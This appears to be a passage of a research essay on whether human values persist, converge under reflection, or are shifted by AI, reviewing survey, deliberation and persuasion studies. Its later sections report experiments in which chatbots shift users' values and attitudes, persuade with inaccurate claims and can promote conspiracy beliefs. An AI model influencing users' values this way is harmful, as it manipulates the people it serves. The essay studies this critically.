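Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, matched about 20,000 people in 17 African countries to estimates of how many people the slave trades had taken from their ethnic groups. A loss one standard deviation larger went with trust roughly 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations lower. This difference is small next to the differences between individuals, but striking given that the slave trades ended more than a century ago. Groups near the coast lost more people, and their descendants trust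 others less. Nunn and Wantchekon found no such link between trust and living near the coast outside Africa, as one would expect if the slave trades were the cause.

The main criticism is that neighbouring places are not independent evidence. If a study covers 100 districts in five valleys, and the districts within each valley are nearly identical, it has only about five independent observations. A standard test that counts 100 will make the result look about 4.5 times as strong as it should (the square root of 100/5).

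Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, examined 27 studies of this kind. He replaced the historical cause with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, as climate does, and found that these commonly fitted the modern outcome better than the real history had. The reported certainty of such findings is therefore often far too high, though the plough and the slave trades may still have had effects. Studying the children of immigrants removes the influence of local laws but doesn't fully solve this problem, because their parents' home countries are also neighbours.

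Even if an effect of this kind is real, societies could still move in a common direction. Women's employment rose greatly in twentieth-century Europe, where most people descend from plough users. Countries can stay in the same order while all of them move, just as Ana, Ben and Chloe did while each became less traditional. Persistence studies mostly explain the order. They give a value learner a reason to measure each country separately, but no forecast of where a country will go next.

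### What old books can show

The World Values Survey began in 1981, so its record is too short to distinguish a lasting direction from a slow change that later reverses. Researchers who want a longer record have to use texts.

Greenfield (2013), in *The Changing Psychology of Culture From 1800 Through 2000*, counted words in a large collection of digitised books. In American books, "obliged" became rarer and "choose" more common, which fits a shift from duty towards individual choice as people moved to cities. But Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, point out that the collection includes each book once, however many people read it, and that scientific writing takes up a growing share of it. Suppose novels use "duty" 100 times per million words and textbooks use it 10 times. If textbooks grow from a tenth of the collection to half, the overall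 rate falls from 91 to 55 per million, even though novelists and textbook writers use the word as often as before.

Newer methods measure which words appear in similar contexts. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely American texts associated each occupation with women. The associations followed changes in women's share of those jobs, which is a good check that the method measures something real. It also makes the associations hard to interpret as values, because a writer who refers to nurses as "she" may be describing the hospital as it was, without thinking that nurses ought to be women.

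Old texts can show which arguments people made in public, and when. When writers stop defending a practice that their grandparents took for granted, or start having to defend it, opinion among people who write has probably changed. Petitions record the views of more people. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, which makes those petitions closer to a survey than treatises are. We can learn little from either source about people who couldn't write or whose writing nobody kept, including nearly all enslaved people. An AI model trained on historical text would have the same gaps.

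### Reversals, and young men and women

There is no worldwide picture of the past few years yet. The latest completed round of the World Values Survey, the seventh, closed with a final update in April 2024 that included interviews held in India in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Combined with the European Values Study, the round covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. The eighth round began in January 2024 and is due to run through 2026, as the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* reports. The European Values Study began its own new fieldwork in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

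National polls show that a trend in values can reverse for part of a population. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) found that 68 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, slightly below the record of 71 percent, but that support among Republicans had fallen from 55 to 41 percent in about three years. A forecast that support would keep rising would have been only slightly wrong for the country as a whole but badly wrong for Republicans.

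Development may also change how societies divide. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, used an algorithm to sort each country's survey respondents into the two groups with the most similar opinions. In less developed countries, the culturally conservative group usually had a majority. In more developed ones, the groups were closer in size and more liberal. This fits modernisation theory on average, but it also means a rich country's average may describe few of its people. In the United States, the two groups moved further apart between 2008 and 2020.

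One such division is between young men and young women. In a 30-country survey that Ipsos and King's College London published in March 2025, more than half of Generation Z men, but just over a third of Generation Z women, agreed that efforts to promote women's equality had gone so far that they discriminated against men. The simplest version of modernisation theory cannot easily explain this gap, because brothers and sisters grow up with the same national income. Something else must separate them, such as what they see online or how each sex is doing at school and work.

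But one survey can't show that young men have turned back. Young women may have moved further in the direction both were already going, like country A in the table above. The survey question was also about whether efforts toward equality have gone too far, and those efforts have grown. A son with exactly his father's idea of equality could therefore answer differently than his father would have at his age. To find a reversal, researchers would need to ask young men in successive years about something more stable, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl.

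### Forecasts that could fail

Both sides can explain almost any past trend, so the best test is a forecast published before the data exist. To their credit, Inglehart and Welzel tried this. Before the 2005–06 survey round, they published a formula and the positions it predicted on the cultural map for about 120 countries, nearly half of which the survey had never covered.

Inglehart and Welzel also tried the formula on 64 societies from the round of 1999–2001. It missed by 0.36 on the traditional axis and 0.37 on the self-expression axis, on a map that runs from about −2 to +2. For 12 newly surveyed countries, the average error was 0.34, compared with 1.43 from guessing the midpoint of every question and 0.99 from guessing the world average. The formula did much better than either guess, but Inglehart and Welzel seem to have estimated its weights from the same 64 societies, which would make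 its errors there smaller than those of a true forecast.

Both comparisons are about where countries stand at a given time, so neither tests whether values move in a predictable direction. For a country that has been surveyed before, the natural baseline is a forecast of no change. In the published formula, an extra $1,000 of income per person raises self-expression by 0.031. A country whose income per person grew by $2,000 in five years should therefore move by about 0.06, a sixth of the formula's average error. Over so short a period, it would be very hard to forecast more accurately than by repeating the last survey's result.

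The critics' figures for 29 countries allow a rough version of this test over a longer period. A forecast of no change would have been off by 0.038 on average, while a forecast that emancipative values would rise by 0.05 in every country would have been off by 0.047. This comparison is a little unfair to Welzel, who expects values to change at different speeds in different countries, and it leaves out the countries that were already free in 1995, where values did rise. But a theory about the whole world should also work in the places where its predictions are most uncertain.

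The critics also tested a related forecast. Welzel expects countries to become more democratic when their people's values are ahead of their institutions, and less democratic when those values lag behind. His theory predicted that 37 countries would become more democratic after 2013. By about 2020, seven of them had, while nine had become less democratic. The predicted shifts explained 1 percent of the variation in the actual ones. Seven years is a short time to test a theory about generations, and the forecast concerned governments rather than values, but it could have succeeded, so its failure is still informative.

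A fair contest would use the same questions and countries for everyone. Modernisers would register a formula that converts growth, education and the replacement of generations into an expected change for each country. Researchers would put in the actual growth figures afterwards, so that an unexpected recession would not count against the theory. Supporters of the rival view would register their own forecasts, for example that countries will move towards their neighbours or towards countries with the same religion. Everyone would compete against no change, with the score

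skill = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast / average squared error of no change).

A score of 0 means the forecast was only as accurate as assuming no change, and a negative score means it was less accurate. If assuming no change gave a mean squared error of 16 and the forecast gave one of 12, the forecast's skill would be 0.25.

With 1,000 respondents per survey, the standard error of a change in a percentage is about 2 points, so a predicted rise of 2 points in one country could easily go undetected. Averaged over 60 countries, the error falls to about 0.3 points, but only if the countries are independent, which Kelly's criticism gives reason to doubt. The organisers should therefore report the score separately for each region. A formula that succeeded in Europe but failed in Asia and Africa would describe recent Western history rather than a general law.

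Interviewers have already collected many of the answers for the eighth round, so forecasts for it would count only if the forecasters had not seen any of them. The ninth round would be a cleaner test. Forecasts should also cover later rounds, because modernisers expect most of the change to come from people who are still children.

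## Whether reflection changes values, and whether people then agree

An AI system could aim for what people would want if they had thought things through, as Yudkowsky proposed with coherent extrapolated volition, instead of forecasting how their values will change. This requires a person's values to settle after enough reflection, and for a whole society, different people would also have to reach roughly the same values.

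Researchers can test three claims separately. Reflection has to change people's views, or a system could simply ask them what they think now. The change has to last, or it is only another fluctuation. And people have to reach the same views from different starting points and by different routes. There is good evidence that reflection changes views, mixed evidence that the changes last, and very little evidence on where different routes lead.

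### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss balanced briefing materials and question experts, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at home and hardly changed their views.

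The participants did change their views. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 percent. Both parties moved in the same direction, and Republicans moved further. Over the weekend, the average gap between the parties on the five most divisive immigration proposals narrowed by about a third, from 3.8 to 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The gap on a Green New Deal grew from 4.6 to 5.0, though that could easily be due to chance.

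People who started at the extremes moved the most. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 rated it 6.5 on average after the discussion. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because answers fluctuate and someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction.

Facts alone don't seem to have this effect. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A system that tried to predict Alice's considered view by asking what she would think if she knew more might therefore miss much of how talking to other people would change it.

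### What was left months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up with the same people in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* They combined each person's answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into one score from liberal to conservative. The parties had moved closer together on 20 of these proposals. Ten months after the weekend, however, participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and a comparison with the control group showed no clear lasting effect.

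Their voting looked very different, though. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement, since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to. But the two groups may also have differed from the start, so the weekend may have caused only part of the difference. The researchers' predictions of participants' votes, based on their answers before the weekend, were about right for most people and mainly underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores.

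Opinions lasted better in a later online poll about elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up records the views of more than 500 participants before, just after and three months after they deliberated. Unlike most such reports, it gives separate figures for policies, factual beliefs and a goal. The table shows Republicans' answers.

| Statement | Agreed before | Just after | Three months later | Share of the change that remained |
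|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: citizens should be able to register to vote online | 30% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| Factual belief: more ways to register mean more chances for fraud | 57% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| Goal: everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 72% | 90% | 81% | 50% |

About half of each change lasted. The elections poll may have had more lasting effects than the Dallas one because of its subject, or just because its follow-up came after three months rather than ten. The organisers also chose which results to highlight. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports "some persistent opinion changes" among more than 400 young people who deliberated in July 2024, but the abstract gives no figures.

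As with Marta and the cameras, a new policy opinion need not mean new values. A Republican may come to support online registration after he stops believing that it leads to fraud, while valuing honest elections as much as before. The goal in the last row is closer to a value, but it still concerns only one institution. To find out whether deliberation changes values in Schwartz's sense, researchers would need to give participants a values questionnaire before and after.

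Correcting people's beliefs may be enough if a system only has to serve their informed preferences. Yudkowsky's proposal needs more, because he expected reflection to change people's character as well as their knowledge.

### Arguments about eating meat

Deliberation mixes facts, arguments and social contact, so experiments with a single moral argument are easier to interpret. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided students in four large philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read an essay against eating meat, and the other read an essay on giving to charity. Each group then had a 50-minute discussion and could watch a related video. The analysis included 1,143 students.

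About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group and 29 percent of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable effect on purchases, which makes the result more convincing. But when the team gave students restaurant vouchers, in each group only 10 percent of those who used them bought a meal without meat or fish.

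Singer's charity essay had no such success. Students who read it agreed less than the others that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Perhaps it annoyed them, or perhaps they had a clearer idea of what they would have to give up.

The results also differed by teaching assistant. Among students in the meat group, who had all read the same essay, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 percent under one assistant to 59 percent under another. With nine assistants and about 60 students each, we would expect a range of roughly 19 points by chance alone. The observed range was 32 points, which suggests that who presents an argument can affect what people conclude. However, the researchers could not fully randomise which students were in which class, so the students may have differed too.

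*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which the assistants had a variety of diets. In the first, those teaching the meat material had all been vegetarians. Agreement among the students rose from 37 percent before the class to 54 percent a few days after, whether or not they had watched a film about factory farms. Meat purchases fell again.

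It is less clear how long such effects last. The researchers estimate that the first effect lasted at least several weeks, and COVID-19 ended their plan to follow students in the second experiment for a year or more. They describe an experiment by Jalil and others in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. But in a dataset of more than 100,000 meals, students randomly chosen to receive information about meat and climate change reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years.

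Even a permanent change in diet might not be a change in values, since a student who has always hated cruelty may only have learned how factory farms work. The essay answered some common objections, and the assistants covered both sides in discussion, but the students had no assigned reading in defence of eating meat. Their agreement shows that the argument can persuade people, but we don't know how many would still accept it after reading the best reply.

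### Hearing the same cases in a different order

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. You could flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person, or you could push a hiker into its path to stop it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether these actions are morally different. People who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two actions alike than people who consider the switch first, even though both groups consider both cases.

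Philosophers' training doesn't seem to protect them from order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to a good end as worse than killing someone as a side effect. The effect on principles is a bigger problem for extrapolation than the effect on judgments. Philosophers often test principles against cases, so if the order of the cases influences the principles, more reflection could build on that influence instead of correcting it.

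Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. They asked half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, other researchers have since confirmed the findings.

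Still, fifteen seconds is not much reflection, and the participants answered everything in one sitting. If both groups would have given the same answers a week later, the order of the cases changed only what they said that day. A defender of extrapolation could also reply that an ideal reasoner would consider them in every order. That may be right, but the reasoner would then need a rule for combining the different results, and people might disagree about that rule too.

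### Judging which value is wiser

Researchers can also ask people which changes in values they consider improvements, without trying to change anyone's values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what an AI system should pay attention to when it answers divisive questions, such as a request for advice on abortion. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into what they call a moral graph, with arrows pointing towards the values judged wiser.

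In the trial, 89 percent of participants considered the final graph fair, even if others did not vote their value the wisest. That is encouraging, but people can accept a procedure as fair and still disagree with its result. The stories could also influence which values people judge wiser, because a sympathetic account can make almost any change sound like growth. Researchers could check this by writing equally sympathetic stories about opposite changes, such as from obedience to independence and from independence to obedience. If people called both changes wiser, they would be judging the stories rather than the values.

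In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a mediator. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a group statement and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But people who still want different things can support the same vague statement, so agreement on a text is weak evidence that their values have converged.

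Later work hasn't settled this. The online poll about elections, which used an AI-assisted discussion platform, shows that opinions formed in such a setting can partly last for three months. But its design cannot separate the platform's effect from the discussion's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Edelman and Lowe wrote with others, extends the work on values from chatbots to institutions, but it is a proposal and does not test whether people converge.

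### Whether later approval shows that a change was good

People can be glad of a change in their values even when someone manipulated them into it, so their approval afterwards doesn't show that reflection improved their values. In the choice-blindness experiments, many participants defended opinions that were the opposite of those they had just given. Elsa, in Ammann's example, would say that the cult was right to make her love jazz. People also tend to remember having always held their present views, so some may not realise there is a change to evaluate.

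Approval still carries some information, but possibly not much. Suppose that 90 percent of people who changed through fair discussion are glad a year later, and so are 75 percent of those who changed through manipulation. If half of all changes were fair, the chance that a glad person's change was fair is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.55.

That is only slightly above one half. For someone who regrets the change, the chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or 0.29. With these invented numbers, regret is stronger evidence against a change than approval is for it.

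Researchers could improve the test by telling people how they came to change. They would explain who chose the arguments and what was left out, present the missing side, and then ask again whether people approve of the change. This test is harder to pass, though committed members of a cult might still pass it. Disclosure can also make people reject a good change, because they may resent having been manipulated into a view they would have accepted for good reasons anyway.

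### A study that compares end points

To test whether reflection has a stable result, researchers could give participants the same arguments but randomly vary the order and the source. The source could be, for example, a human discussion leader, an AI system or a written text. A control group would answer only the questionnaires. The researchers should measure broad values, factual beliefs and policy opinions separately, at least twice before presenting the arguments, to learn how much the answers fluctuate. They would repeat the questions after a week, a year, three years and five years.

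Everyone would eventually have heard the same arguments, so if the randomised groups still differed after five years, that would show that the order mattered. Equal averages would not prove that order had no effect, because one order might make traditional people more traditional and liberal people more liberal. The researchers should therefore also compare the effects of different orders among people with similar starting values.

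Testing whether people with different starting values converge requires a separate comparison. Suppose two camps begin 2.0 points apart on some value. Five years later, the gap is 1.0 point among people who deliberated and 1.8 points in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 0.8 points of convergence, but half the original gap remains among those who deliberated.

By the usual formula, a study would need about 1,570 people per route at the final survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two routes. Measuring people's values at the start would reduce that number, but using discussion groups would increase it, because the answers of people who talk to one another are not independent. The researchers should also decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as the same end point. Otherwise, a study with too few people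 could find no difference and appear to show that everyone had converged.

If each person would reach the same values regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments, but people who started with different values would still disagree, a system could predict what one person would want on reflection but not what everyone would want. If the order did affect the values a person reached, whoever chose it would partly determine the result.

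## Whether AI systems change the values they are meant to learn

If the order of arguments affects the values people reach, a chatbot could influence those values just by answering, because every answer puts some considerations first and leaves others out. Training may reward such influence, as Carroll and colleagues show with a model.

To find out whether AI systems change people's values, a study has to measure those values, not only beliefs or attitudes. It also has to measure them again long after people used the AI, so that passing influences have time to fade.

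None of the experiments described below passes both tests. Kanwal and Tran call AI's role in shaping human values unavoidable, but their opening examples include obsessive fandom, emotional dependence on chatbots and voters' attitudes, none of which is a value in Schwartz's sense.

### A shift in values that lasted minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values most directly. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. For each, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and then rated 19 of Schwartz's portraits, a different 19 each time. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. The researchers told the chatbots not to promote any value or recommend any action.

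The chats still shifted people's priorities towards personal interests (openness to change and self-enhancement) and away from social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, the three chat groups moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from a rise in self-enhancement. Ratings of self-transcendence hardly changed and fell mainly relative to participants' other values, so participants had not come to care much less about others.

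By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference between the people who had chatted and those who had read had disappeared. At the average pace of change in Lersch's panels, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations would take almost sixty years, so the chats probably just brought success and status to mind for a while. Daily chats might change values by Bardi and Goodwin's automatic route, but each person in the experiment had only one chat. The chats also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time spent on the dilemma could explain part of the shift.

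A value learner that asked users about their priorities at the end of a conversation could record its own temporary influence as their values. Users' ratings of the chatbot would do little to correct this error, because Rahman and colleagues found no clear link between how people rated the chatbot and how much it influenced them.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower outcome after a longer delay in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant discussed four acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating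 was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

Among the 47 people who returned, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the discussion, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 who also had low ratings, the low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither change during that time was statistically significant. Ratings of the acts in the neutral chats also fell by 0.17 over those two weeks, the same amount as the high ratings.

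High ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. The neutral chats are a poor check on this, since they covered acts with both high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the problem out. A larger study could avoid it by randomising which way the chatbot argues. Despite the paper's title, the study measured views of particular acts, which are closer to attitudes than to values. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts did not change consistently, which suggests that the influence was narrow.

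### Political attitudes after a month and after ten

The largest trials concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which in most cases tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 40 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, so a system can influence people without much information about them.

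*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Elite competitive debaters, who could prepare in advance and win up to £1,000, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

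In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on political attitudes responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

That looks much like the settled dispositions model, with a small lasting change added. If the change in attitudes had kept fading at the rate GPT-4o's effect did in its first month, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and methods, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and a little stays. It is unknown whether these small lasting changes add up over many conversations.

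The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither effect was detectable.

Even if a change in attitudes lasted, that would not show whether it was legitimate. In the political experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied to them.

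Lasting change may be easier to produce in factual beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used AI dialogues to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and followed people for two months. In a 2026 preprint, Costello and others found that language models can also convince people of conspiracies.

### Suggestions while writing

People can also absorb opinions from an AI that never argues with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

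*Reactive Writers* (2026) analyses 1,291 writing sessions and suggests how this might happen. An assistant with a positive view of social media often brought up global connection, while a critical one brought up addiction, bullying and loneliness. People's finished texts partly followed these topics. As with the chats about dilemmas, the assistant may mainly affect what people think about.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extends the finding to autocomplete. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that attitudes shifted even when the experimenters had warned participants about the bias.

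### What the experiments leave out

| Study | What it measured | A broad value? | Last measurement | Effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Schwartz's value groups | Yes | Same session | Gone |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of immoral acts | No, but close | Two weeks | Still present |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in conspiracy theories | No | Two months | Still present |
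| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | No | One month | 36–42% left |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political attitudes | No | 5–10 months | About 14% left |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations from a £1 bonus | No | 4.5 months | Not detectable |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion of social media | No | Straight after writing | Present |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Attitudes on social issues | No | Straight after writing | Present |

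No experiment in the table gave people a values questionnaire weeks or months after they had used AI, and none tested months of regular use. A ten-month follow-up of a 14-minute conversation measures how long the effects of that conversation last, not the effects of daily use. The two largest trials recruited only adults, though values seem to change most among the young.

Recommender feeds have been part of daily life for longer, but the evidence on them is divided. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists six randomised experiments as evidence that feeds can create echo chambers, which entrench people's opinions by repeatedly showing them a single agreeable view. It also lists studies with opposing findings, and one study, by Hosseinmardi and others, appears on both lists. Systematic reviews have not reached a firm conclusion.

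Null results from such trials would also be hard to interpret. If someone had used a feed for ten years, and her opinions stayed the same when researchers changed it for three months, the feed may never have affected her opinions, or it may have shaped them years earlier.

### How a feedback loop could narrow values

Influence on individuals could have a larger effect if it fed back into training. Developers train a model on what people write and prefer, and the model's answers then favour views that are common in those data. Users treat the answers as independent advice and move towards those views. Their later messages and ratings, in which the common views are even more common, become training data for the next model. If this repeats often enough, rarer views could disappear.

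Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model in which one AI and many users estimate an unknown number. Each makes their own noisy observations. The AI combines the users' estimates and reports the result, and the users count it as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own estimates. Everyone therefore becomes more confident than the observations justify. The group locks in a false answer if

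number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same weight as one's own. If an AI trusts each of its 100 users at 0.2 and they each trust it at 0.1, the product of these three numbers is 2, and the group never settles on the truth. If the users trust the AI at only 0.04, the product is 0.8, and their own observations eventually correct the error.

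Whether a large number of users makes lock-in almost certain depends on how confident the AI becomes. If it gave each of 100 users a weight of only 0.01, so that it claimed little more certainty than one typical user, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that there is a true answer that users could fail to find. People dispute whether there is one for values, so the more relevant danger there is that people agree too early.

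The team also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no other source of new evidence. Answers from copies of one language model may also converge more readily than those of 100 real people.

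For real data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety in these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the feedback argument predicts. On one alternative measure, though, it bent upwards on the third date.

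A new version could change what people write for other reasons, such as attracting people who want help with tasks it does better. To address this, the team compared the most active 1 percent of users with themselves over time. Variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure. The team calls the evidence preliminary and says it doesn't know why the drops occurred.

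The messages are also an indirect measure of values. If thousands of students ask about the same set text on religion, their messages become more alike, but their beliefs differ as much as before. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research in which AI suggestions made writing more alike and closer to Western norms, and Indian writers described Indian festivals in more generic or exoticised terms. The writers may still value their traditions as much as before.

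Moving people in similar directions doesn't necessarily make them more alike. Rahman and colleagues found that three chatbots shifted people in similar directions, but people's rankings of their priorities did not detectably converge.

### Reasons to doubt a lasting influence

Sceptics can point out that adults' values are hard to move by any means. Keskintürk found that marriage, unemployment and retirement had no substantive effect on political views, so it would be surprising if a chatbot had a larger one. In the persuasion trials, most of the effect on attitudes disappeared within months, which fits this expectation.

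The trials probably also overstate AI's influence outside the laboratory. Participants were paid and gave the conversation their attention for about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. A chatbot's user also hears from family, coworkers, politicians and advertisers, many of whom push in other directions. If AI only replaces a partisan leaflet with a similar argument, its net effect may be close to zero.

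This is a good case against large, rapid changes in adults, but a weaker one against small changes that many people share. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population only to about the 54th percentile, but in the earlier illustration of cohort replacement, a society would need about 13 years to move that far. Rival influences also cancel out less if most of them start to come through the same few models. Rahman and colleagues found that one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma were far more alike than the people's own messages. And we can infer little from settled adults about a 13-year-old who asks a chatbot for advice every day.

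### A study that could settle it

The best evidence would come from a panel study that randomly assigns people's access to AI and then follows them for at least five years. The main difficulty is finding people who don't already use it. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone.

Researchers could still encourage a random half of participants to use AI, for example by giving them a free subscription. Suppose 80 percent of that half became daily users, compared with 60 percent of the others. If daily use shifted a value by 0.10 standard deviations, the two halves would differ by only 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 39,000 people per group, 25 times as many as detecting a difference of 0.10. The required number grows as more of the comparison group takes up AI without the subscription.

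Randomising the style of the system avoids this problem because everyone can use AI. One version might answer straight away, while another first asks what matters to the user. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could run such trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. But comparing styles misses any influence they share. If Rahman and colleagues had compared only the three chatbots with one another, they would have found no difference and missed the shift. A convincing study therefore needs both kinds of randomisation.

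The trial should include adolescents, because their values are less settled and some have not yet started using AI regularly. Schools that already plan to introduce an assistant could do so in random order, which would provide a comparison group for a year or two. Randomising whole schools would also make pupils who use the assistant less likely to influence those in the comparison group. Parents and pupils should both consent, and either should be able to withdraw at any time. No version of the assistant should be designed to change pupils' values, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial if pupils become distressed or dependent on the system.

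Participants would complete Schwartz's questionnaire twice before the trial and every six months once it began. They should answer at least a day after their last use of AI, so that the scores don't just reflect a recent chat. With their permission, the researchers would also record behaviour such as volunteering, and how often participants used AI and for what, including systems outside the trial. In a final year, everyone would use the same version. Differences that disappeared in that year would have depended on continued use of the different versions, while those that remained would be better evidence of durable change.

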